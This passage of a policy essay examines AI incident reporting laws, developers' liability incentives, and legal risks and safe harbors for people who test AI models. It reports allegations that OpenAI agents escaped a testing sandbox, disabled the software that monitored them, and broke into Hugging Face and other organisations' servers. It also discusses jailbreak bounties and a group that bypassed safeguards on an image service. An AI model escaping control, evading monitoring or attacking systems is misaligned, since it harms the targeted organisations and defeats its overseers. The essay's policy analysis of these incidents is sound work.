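SB 53's wording supports reporting. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents appear to have done both. The damage was far below the law's threshold, but the deception category requires evidence of increased risk, not a catastrophe. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally. A cautious company would probably have reported the breach, but one that wanted to avoid reporting it would have had a serious legal argument.

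More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report, although reports are meant to give the government information it lacks. Determining whether an incident qualifies is even harder for outside parties. Hugging Face could have filed a report with California as a member of the public, but the form requires an explanation of why the incident qualifies, and the victim of a hack can't know whether the AI model also deceived its developer.

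A report might not have contained much anyway, because California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. They would give agencies power to investigate and to adjust the rules as the technology changes, and would require reports of unexpected behavior, dangerous new capabilities and failed safeguards even before anyone is hurt.

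More reporting would take up companies' time while they are trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, with details to follow once the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent matters could go into periodic reports. New York could adopt some of these ideas without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements. The office may not be able to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because that definition is written into the act.

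### Complaint systems open to everyone

US agencies have collected reports about other products for much longer. The FDA's MedWatch program accepts reports of bad reactions to drugs from both patients and doctors. Manufacturers must also pass on reports they receive, within 15 days if a reaction is serious and not on the drug's label. The FDA receives roughly two million reports a year about drugs, most of them through manufacturers. The FTC received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year. People may not think of the FTC as the place to report a chatbot, and no law requires OpenAI to forward the complaints it receives.

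The volume of reports helps the FDA spot reactions that are too rare to appear in clinical trials. But individual reports are often weak evidence because they may be incomplete, duplicated or wrong about the cause. Publicity about a drug can also sharply increase the number of reports. And the reports can't show how common a reaction is, because the FDA doesn't know how many people took the drug without a problem or had a reaction and never reported it. Complaints about chatbots would have the same limits.

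An agency can also receive the right complaints and still fail to act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepts complaints from drivers and publishes them without personal details. For years it received complaints about General Motors cars that stalled. The ignition switch could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. NHTSA twice considered a formal investigation into airbags that had failed to deploy and decided against it.

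A lawsuit did more to expose the defect. Brooke Melton died in a crash in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for them found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, which had made the problem harder to trace. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The agency had reports from many drivers, but the family's lawyers could question GM's staff under oath and had an engineer who took the switches apart.

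The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs a system that resembles coordinated disclosure with a very short embargo. Anyone can use its website, SaferProducts.gov, to report an injury or a danger from a consumer product. The agency generally sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days and publishes it ten business days later, along with the company's response if the company wants it included. A company can object that a report is inaccurate. In 2012, a company that had sued under a pseudonym persuaded a federal judge to keep a report about its product off the site.

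Plaintiffs' lawyers search these databases for complaints that resemble their clients' cases. An earlier complaint can help show that a company had notice, although courts are much more reluctant to treat it as proof that the product caused an injury. The state AI laws give families no similar way to look for earlier incidents before they sue. After suing, they can still request the developer's copy of a report in discovery, because the laws exempt reports from public records requests but do not make them privileged in court.

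### H.R. 9333 and starting with security

When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, he said Congress should pass a similar one, according to the Springfield Business Journal. A federal bill, H.R. 9333, was introduced in the House a few weeks earlier. It would define terms including vulnerabilities, hazards, accidents and catastrophes, and would move toward federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

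McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that governments should first collect reports of AI security incidents and add other harms once they have the staff and systems to handle them. Governments already know how to share information about software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this helps companies as well as the public. Injury data is more contentious because it can increase companies' liability. McGregor describes the CPSC's authority to publish information about dangerous products as hard-won and still contested, and adds that no agency has ever tracked harms from software in the same way.

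Treating security separately from other kinds of safety is also practical, because the people who work on each have different methods and priorities. McGregor thinks that forcing either group to use the other's reporting rules slows adoption. Governments that start with security should label their data as covering only security incidents. Otherwise, people might take a database with no suicides in it as evidence that chatbots had not contributed to any.

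AI companies may want protections like those NASA gives pilots before they volunteer much information. McGregor believes that fear of lawsuits already discourages them from sharing incidents. Companies would probably share security reports more readily than reports of injured users, because fewer security reports describe someone who might sue.

What a federal database covered would also depend on how it defined a security incident. Wei and Heim use the term for cases in which outsiders compromise an AI system. That definition could exclude the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's models were the attackers and nobody had compromised them. A definition that included attacks by AI systems would cover that breach and the case of the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

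### The harms that families sue over

A reporting system that started with security incidents would leave out most of the cases that families have taken to court. Nobody hacked the chatbots that Jane Doe and Megan Garcia blame for what happened to their sons. The state laws probably wouldn't require a report of one person's suicide either, because the only category it might fit is "loss of control", which doesn't easily describe a chatbot giving harmful advice. A companion app's developer also has no duty to report under these laws if the model it uses was trained with less computing power than they specify.

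Reporting laws do not have to be this narrow. The EU counts a single death as a serious incident, and the CPSC accepts reports of injuries that have happened only once. In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed by State Representative Didech, would set up a system covering large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. As introduced, the bill would have the attorney general accept reports of safety incidents from companies and the public.

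A broader law would require more staff to handle the reports and an agency with the right expertise. California's Office of Emergency Services prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it may not be good at judging whether a chatbot manipulated a teenager. For now, a parent in California who wants the state to act on such a case would do better to write to the attorney general.

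## Does fear of liability make developers ignore reports?

A company that doesn't answer a parent's email about a dangerous chatbot may have too few people reading its mail, but it may also fear liability. A report gives the company notice of the danger, which helps anyone injured later to win a lawsuit, so the company may be better off not receiving, answering or recording it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this fear partly explains why xAI sent only an automated reply to the 2025 jailbreak report. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

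If fear of liability makes developers ignore reports, each successful lawsuit makes them less receptive to the next private report. This argument is stronger for records that a company writes than for reports that it receives. A company can choose not to write an analysis of how its chatbot encouraged self-harm, but a parent who reported the problem by email still has a copy.

### From a report to a verdict

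A report usually gives the developer legal notice of a danger, though a vague one gives less. Courts tend to accept an earlier complaint as notice only if it describes a similar danger, so an email calling a chatbot "creepy" would do little to prove notice in a lawsuit by a family whose child the chatbot told to starve. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that an executive read the complaint, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees, including support staff, learn through their work.

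Having received reports can also increase the damages a company must pay. In 1992 Stella Liebeck spilled McDonald's coffee on her lap and suffered third-degree burns. Her lawyers showed at trial that McDonald's had received more than 700 reports of burns over about ten years. A company witness replied that this number was tiny compared with the number of cups sold. The jury awarded $160,000 in compensation and $2.7 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $480,000, and the two sides later settled. An AI developer with 700 million users could make the same statistical argument about 700 reports, and a jury might also find it unpersuasive.

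But McDonald's got into trouble for serving coffee at the same temperature after the reports, not for reading them. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also protects companies that make repairs, because a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. The rule doesn't cover the report that prompted the repair, though, and California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's own version doesn't apply to strict liability claims. That matters because many of the AI lawsuits are in California. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven filed together, which allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings.

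The argument is weakest in claiming that a company gains by staying ignorant. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known as well as what this one did know. If a company sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people and nobody reads the complaints, a plaintiff can argue that failing to read them was itself careless.

Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court said this applies if a defendant believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately acts to avoid confirming it. A developer that shut its safety inbox because of the reports arriving there might meet a test like that. One that merely understaffed the inbox probably would not, since the court said recklessness and negligence weren't enough. Ignorance therefore still gives a company some legal protection, especially against punitive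 damages, because a company can't consciously disregard a danger it doesn't know about.

### When a developer would rather not know

Whether a developer gains from ignorance also depends on the cost of the repair. Suppose a flaw will injure ten users, all of whom will sue. Each case costs the developer an average of $600,000 if it had no warning of the flaw and $950,000 if it did, the same invented figures as in the earlier law firm example. A repair costs $1 million and prevents eight of the injuries.

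| What happens | Expected payouts | Cost of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never learns of the flaw | $6 million | $0 | $6 million |
| It reads a report and does nothing | $9.5 million | $0 | $9.5 million |
| It reads a report and repairs the flaw | $1.9 million | $1 million | $2.9 million |

Here the developer should want the report, because repairing the flaw saves it $3.1 million. It would prefer not to know about the flaw only if the repair cost more than $4.1 million. If the repair cost between $4.1 million and $7.6 million, the developer would still make it once told, so an unwanted report could prevent eight injuries. Above $7.6 million, it wouldn't repair the flaw even after reading the report.

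Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to avoid reports, but also much of its financial reason to act on them. Weaker liability therefore doesn't necessarily make the developer more willing to listen. If only one in ten injured users sued, all the payouts would fall by 90%, and the developer would prefer not to know about a problem whenever the repair cost more than $410,000.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied a related problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, a company decides whether to pay for research into its product's risks. If the law requires the company to publish the results, consumers learn more of what it knows. But the company does more research if disclosure is voluntary, because it can keep bad results to itself.

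For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or risky, and buyers will pay $100 if they know it's safe, $60 if they know it's risky and $80 if they know that nobody has tested it. If the company must publish the results, testing gives it an even chance of $100 or $60, which averages the same $80 it would get without paying for a test. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't tell whether a silent company skipped the test or is hiding bad news, so they might pay it $70. A company that tests can then publish a good result and get $100, or hide a bad one and get $70. That averages $85, compared with $70 for not testing, so a test is worthwhile if it costs less than $15.

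Polinsky and Shavell found the same pattern when companies are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability the difference disappears. The company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so it doesn't care whether it has to reveal what it knows. American product liability is often not fully strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that influential guidance for judges, published in 1998, moved claims about defective design closer to negligence by having courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

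Under the model, developers may look less hard for problems when the state reporting laws require them to report what they find. This applies less directly to reports from outsiders, because the company doesn't pay for their research and can't decide in advance whether it happens. Outside testing is therefore especially useful where the law discourages companies from testing their own products.

### Sending incident records through lawyers

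McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 and hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents. By June 2026 they had not done so on the scale McGregor wanted. Companies know more than anyone else about why their systems fail, but an injured person who sues can obtain a company's incident records in discovery and use them to help prove harm. A frank account of what went wrong and why is the most useful kind of record, but it also exposes the company to the most legal risk.

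McGregor thinks the pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits awaiting the result. Many companies do keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws. These serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident", but avoiding those words doesn't protect a document from discovery.

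This is the judgment of someone who has spent years asking companies for data, not a measurement of how they behave. Fear of liability probably isn't the whole explanation. Companies were already keeping incidents to themselves in 2018, years before the first families sued over chatbots. They had other reasons to do so, such as embarrassment and competition, and nobody required them to share.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Suppose 40 users report that a companion app encouraged them to stop eating. The lawyers would review the reports and tell the engineers to change how the app handles conversations about food. This would make the app safer without the engineers writing a memo about how it had hurt people.

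This could hide evidence from the people who were hurt. US law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when their purpose is legal advice. Companies have abused this protection before. In 2006 a federal judge found that tobacco companies had used lawyers to control and conceal research on smoking. In 2024 the judge in the government's search monopoly case against Google wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails.

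Involving lawyers can also make repairs worse. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. Some lawyers wanted no written report. McGregor wants lawyers to pass lessons to engineers, but these lawyers did nearly the opposite, for the reason McGregor identifies.

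The protection also has limits. It covers what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still obtain the 40 users' reports. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court reasoned that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. A court could reason the same way about a developer's routine safety reviews. A company that follows McGregor's advice could reduce the risk of hiding evidence by preserving every report and conversation log, and claiming confidentiality only for its lawyers' advice about them.

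### What Florida and California say OpenAI knew

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general claimed that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had "ignored internal and external safety warnings".

The section of Florida's complaint on what OpenAI knew relies mostly on people inside the company. Florida alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing to launch it a day before a rival Google model, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. The section also quotes former employees who complained that products came before safety. Elsewhere, the complaint cites outside studies of how chatbots treat teenagers. Kentucky cited the email to Character.AI's help center, but Florida doesn't cite any private report that an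 outside party sent to OpenAI, so ignoring such reports would not have protected the company from these claims.

Some of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. Florida presents this as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years, although OpenAI also described in the report what it did to reduce that danger. Florida also quotes an April 29, 2025 post in which OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published it more than two weeks after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose case is prominent in the complaint. The post can't show what OpenAI knew before he died, but it could count as notice in later cases.

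A company gains little under Florida's consumer protection law by not knowing about a problem. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Actual knowledge matters more for Florida's gross negligence claim against OpenAI, in which the state accuses the company of consciously disregarding people's safety and reserves the right to seek punitive damages.

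OpenAI did not immediately comment on Florida's suit, but it has denied wrongdoing in similar cases and says it has trained ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Its defense in three private suits over a shooting at Florida State University doesn't depend on what it knew. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argues a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

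A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT. By then he also had a list of incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other organizations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He said that OpenAI had admitted it couldn't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

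California sued on November 16, mainly over the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The word "missed" makes ignorance part of the accusation. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California treats this as evidence of poor monitoring rather than an excuse.

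Much of the information California relies on came from OpenAI. The table combines the complaint with two news reports about it, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

| What California describes | Where the information came from |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI and announced the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and published a report on August 26 |
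| Agents compromising OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI acknowledged a compromise of its research infrastructure in the August report |
| Agents disabling the software that monitored them | A report that OpenAI published in October |
| More capable models being harder to supervise | Research that OpenAI published in November |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing | OpenAI told state investigators. It had made only 27 public |

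The complaint attributes the discovery of other attacks, including one on a foreign government's health database, to "OpenAI and third parties" together.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the breach OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. California disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Neither state has proved its allegations.

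California's suit uses incidents that OpenAI published, which might convince another developer's lawyer that publishing gives prosecutors material. The suit also uses incidents that OpenAI didn't publish. California compares the 80 with the 27 to argue that the company misled people about its safety, and it could demand the larger number because states have subpoena power. Hugging Face would have announced the breach whatever OpenAI did. When outsiders can detect an incident, a company that stays silent delays the evidence and exposes itself to a claim of concealment. Silence is safer for the company when the incident happened entirely inside its own systems and nobody else knows to ask about it.

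### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

Nobody has measured whether AI developers that answer reports end up paying more in court. The closest evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals long feared liability too. Lawyers often advised doctors to say nothing after a mistake, since an admission could help the patient sue.

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating when a patient came to harm, explaining what it found and offering compensation if its care had been at fault. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it said so and defended itself in court. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from before and after the change, between 1995 and 2007, in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010).

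New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years. Monthly liability costs, adjusted for the number of visits, fell by about 59%.

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the program may not explain all of the improvement. Richard Boothman, one of the co-authors, ran the program. A 2018 study by Kachalia and other colleagues had a better design because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with hospitals that didn't. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, and none had worse ones. This is weaker evidence that candor saves money, but good evidence that it doesn't have to cost more.

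Many states passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested these laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They used eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's physicians in one specialty, and compared states as each adopted its law. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, but made little difference for surgeons.

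The likely explanation is that patients can learn from an apology about a mistake they hadn't noticed. Patients usually know when an operation has gone badly, but may not realize that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The law kept the apology out of court, but the patient still had a new reason to sue. Michigan's hospitals also told patients about mistakes, but they offered money with the explanation.

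This suggests that a law making AI developers' replies to reports inadmissible would have little effect by itself. A parent who has reported a chatbot is more like the surgeon's patient, because the parent already knows about the injury and a frank reply reveals less. But a reply that identifies the cause could still lead a parent who only suspected the chatbot to sue.

The Michigan results are harder to apply to AI developers. A surgeon's mistake usually injures one patient, so admitting it settles one claim, but a chatbot flaw may have affected thousands of users, and an admission to one family could help all of them bring claims. Michigan's hospitals also employed their doctors, insured themselves and knew who their patients were. Patients had to give about six months' notice before suing, which gave the hospitals time to investigate and make an offer. Most families who sue AI companies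 don't have to give that notice. A developer could still copy the program for serious injuries, which are few enough for staff to investigate one at a time.

### Laws that change the incentive

If fear of liability makes companies avoid reports, lawmakers could reduce the liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm from the most advanced models. As introduced, it would have protected a developer that had published its safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

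OpenAI's testimony shows that it cared about liability, but not that it had ignored any reports to avoid being liable. The bill might also have given developers an even stronger reason to avoid receiving warnings. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known danger, so leaving a warning unanswered would have been one of the few ways a developer could lose the bill's protection. The bill covered only mass harm, so it would not have affected families' suits over a single death.

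A better approach would give developers legal protection for paying attention to outside reports. Hyperdimensional suggests shielding developers from lawsuits if they meet published best practices for safety. Those practices could include reading outside reports, answering them within a set time and keeping them. Ignoring reports would then increase a developer's legal risk instead of reducing it. However, according to the essay, such limits on liability have tended to erode over time.

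The European Union has moved in the other direction. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the defect or was careless. Damage includes medically recognized harm to mental health. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, and it can be liable for failing to supply a software update needed to keep the product safe.

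This removes much of the benefit of not knowing about a defect. A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defense does not depend on what the company had read. The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence if an injured person presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that never wrote an analysis has less to disclose, so the directive encourages companies to read reports more than it encourages them to write frank accounts of what went wrong.

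It's also unclear how far the directive covers a chatbot's words. Its preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled, under the previous directive, that a newspaper with a harmful health tip was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is like that tip, while an injured user could answer that the chatbot is software and its bad advice is a malfunction.

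## Does fear of legal action keep outside parties from reporting?

Outside parties have legal worries too, because testing a chatbot for dangerous behavior often breaks the company's rules, and a private report identifies the tester to the company. A useful report includes the account, the dates and the exact prompts, which a lawyer would also need to bring a claim. An anonymous post gives the company less information, although the company may still find the account in its logs.

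Few reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 requires testers to open accounts with an address from the bounty platform HackerOne and to put their HackerOne username in the requests they send. Anthropic promises to keep a tester's name confidential unless a court order or other legal process requires it to reveal the name.

The legal risk is mainly to researchers, journalists and campaign groups who deliberately get a model to misbehave. Parents who find alarming messages on a child's phone have broken no rules and risk little by reporting them.

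### What a tester risks

The most likely penalty for trying to get harmful outputs from a model is the loss of an account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that such attempts violate developers' usage policies, and that a company can enforce those policies without going to court. For someone who studies a model for a living, a ban can end the project. The company could also sue for breach of contract, but a few hostile prompts rarely cause losses worth suing over.

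The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or beyond the access one has. A company can also sue under the act, but it usually must have lost at least $5,000. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break the act merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. A tester who types strange prompts into an ordinary account therefore has a good defense. The defense is weaker for a tester whose prompt opens another customer's conversations, or who signs up again under a new name after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

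In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. It defined this as testing or fixing a security flaw in a way that avoids harm and mainly serves to make products safer. Reporting a flaw promptly to the developer is evidence of good faith, so a private report can reduce the risk of federal charges. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own laws. It also refers to security flaws, and a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm may not count as one. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, saying that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

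Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, and security researchers won one in 2015. In October 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for people who test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office thought the research worthwhile, but concluded that the obstacles testers described came mostly from companies' terms and account controls, which an exemption would not change. The refusal left AI testers without the clear permission that security researchers have, at least until the next round in 2027, but it did not make jailbreaking illegal.

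A company's promise cannot remove the legal risk of handling images of child sexual abuse. US federal law makes it a crime to possess them knowingly, whatever the motive. It offers a defense only to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. AI-generated images can be illegal too, so a tester who checks whether an image generator will produce such material could commit a crime if it does. Reporting privately to the company could increase the tester's risk, because online companies that learn of such material must report it to a national center, and the tester may be the person who sent it.

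Researchers can sometimes work around this legal risk. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and sent suspected matches to a Canadian child-protection center, which helped confirm about 1,000 of them. The method finds known images in training data but can't show what a model will generate. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorized organizations test whether models can generate abuse images.

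### Stated fear and recorded cases

Security researchers often say they fear legal action, but most of them report flaws anyway. In 2016, a group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, published an online survey of 414 researchers. Sixty percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure, yet 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. If everyone answered both questions, at least 52% gave both answers, so most of the worried researchers still usually told the vendor.

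The respondents volunteered, so people with strong views about disclosure may have been more likely to answer. The survey would also have missed anyone who had already left the field out of fear. HackerOne asked about actual behavior in a survey of about 1,700 hackers, published in 2018. Nearly one in four said they had failed to report a flaw because the company had no channel for reporting it. HackerOne sells such channels, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding suggests that some flaws go unreported for reasons unrelated to the law.

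Nobody appears to have run a comparable survey of people who test AI models. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, writes that many researchers do not report the AI flaws they find, but gives no number. Farid Johnson blames the lack of both legal protection and a system for distributing reports.

Most known penalties against AI testers involve their accounts. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could closely reproduce frames from films. Midjourney banned Southen, then banned a new account Southen had opened to continue the work. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, including Marco Figueroa, who managed AI bug bounties at Mozilla. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes restrictive terms and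 the suspension of researchers who report flaws as common ways AI companies block safety research.

Lawsuits are much rarer. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer suing someone who tested its model in good faith and reported the result. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had bypassed the safeguards on its AI image service, under both the anti-hacking act and the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. But Microsoft said the group had used stolen customer credentials and resold the access. OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT, but only while defending itself in a lawsuit the newspaper had already brought.

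Campaign groups have a more worrying precedent from social media. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later ran the tests of ChatGPT with invented 13-year-olds, over its research into hate speech. X claimed, among other things, that the group had breached its terms of service and violated the anti-hacking act. A federal judge dismissed the suit about eight months later, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. A lone researcher without the group's lawyers might have withdrawn the findings.

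The shortage of lawsuits could mean that testers exaggerate the risk, or that fear of being sued keeps people from running the tests most likely to provoke a company. Nobody has the count needed to distinguish these explanations, which is the number of people who decided not to test or report.

### What safe harbors promise

A company can remove much of the risk by offering a safe harbor. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers not to sue testers or suspend their accounts if the testers acted in good faith and followed accepted disclosure practice. An independent body, such as a university, could vouch for researchers so that a company would not choose its own critics. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, but according to Stanford HAI, none of the seven developers the team assessed offered comprehensive protection.

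The Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The word "academic" leaves it unclear whether a journalist or a campaign group would qualify. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that Congress create the protection by law, so that it would not depend on each company's goodwill.

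In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. The table compares it with the 2024 proposal and Anthropic's bug bounty policy.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anthropic's bounty policy, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing it covers** | Good-faith research on AI safety, security and trustworthiness | Tests for flaws, vulnerabilities or unintended outcomes in the company's own AI systems | Tests for vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, but not of what models say |
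| **Legal action by the company** | None if the tester follows disclosure practice | None, and the company won't report the tester | None if the tester follows the policy |
| **Terms of service and accounts** | No suspension for good-faith testing | Limited exemption from terms that would interfere with the research | No exemption stated |
| **Who judges good faith** | Not the company alone | The tester and the company, with best practice as the guide if they disagree | Anthropic alone |

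HackerOne's version would help a researcher who gets a companion app to encourage self-harm, because it covers unintended outcomes even when no security has failed. If someone else sued, the company would also confirm, at the researcher's request, that the work was done in good faith. But the promise binds only the company that makes it, so if the app runs on another developer's model, that developer could still suspend the researcher's account or sue.

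Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. The disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed in May included the security safe harbor. The fields for both safe harbors are blank in HackerOne's record of the bounty policy that replaced that program, though this may only be because nobody had filled them in.

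None of these documents mentions a tester who later sues the company or testifies against it. HackerOne's wording gives little protection to someone who planned a lawsuit from the start, because the tester must use the findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the system or its users. Refusing to hand over findings without payment can also count as bad faith, and a company might try to describe a settlement demand as such a refusal, even if it came from an injured child's lawyer. Someone who reports a flaw and decides a year later to sue is better protected, since HackerOne says a company cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

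Anthropic's policy is stricter. Testers must work for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic, which would rule out an expert witness preparing for a trial. They also need Anthropic's written confirmation before revealing a vulnerability to a third party, which, read literally, includes their own lawyer.

Testimony is safer when a court compels it, because courts generally won't enforce a private agreement that would stop someone from obeying a subpoena. Federal trade secret law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither rule prevents a company from closing the tester's account.

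### Bounties that require silence

Some developers invite testers to look for dangerous jailbreaks but require them to sign an NDA first. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to private campaigns. In one of these, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants looked for a single prompt that would make the model answer five questions about biological dangers. Under the program's rules, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but kept the NDA.

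Anthropic runs a similar program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its ban on disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

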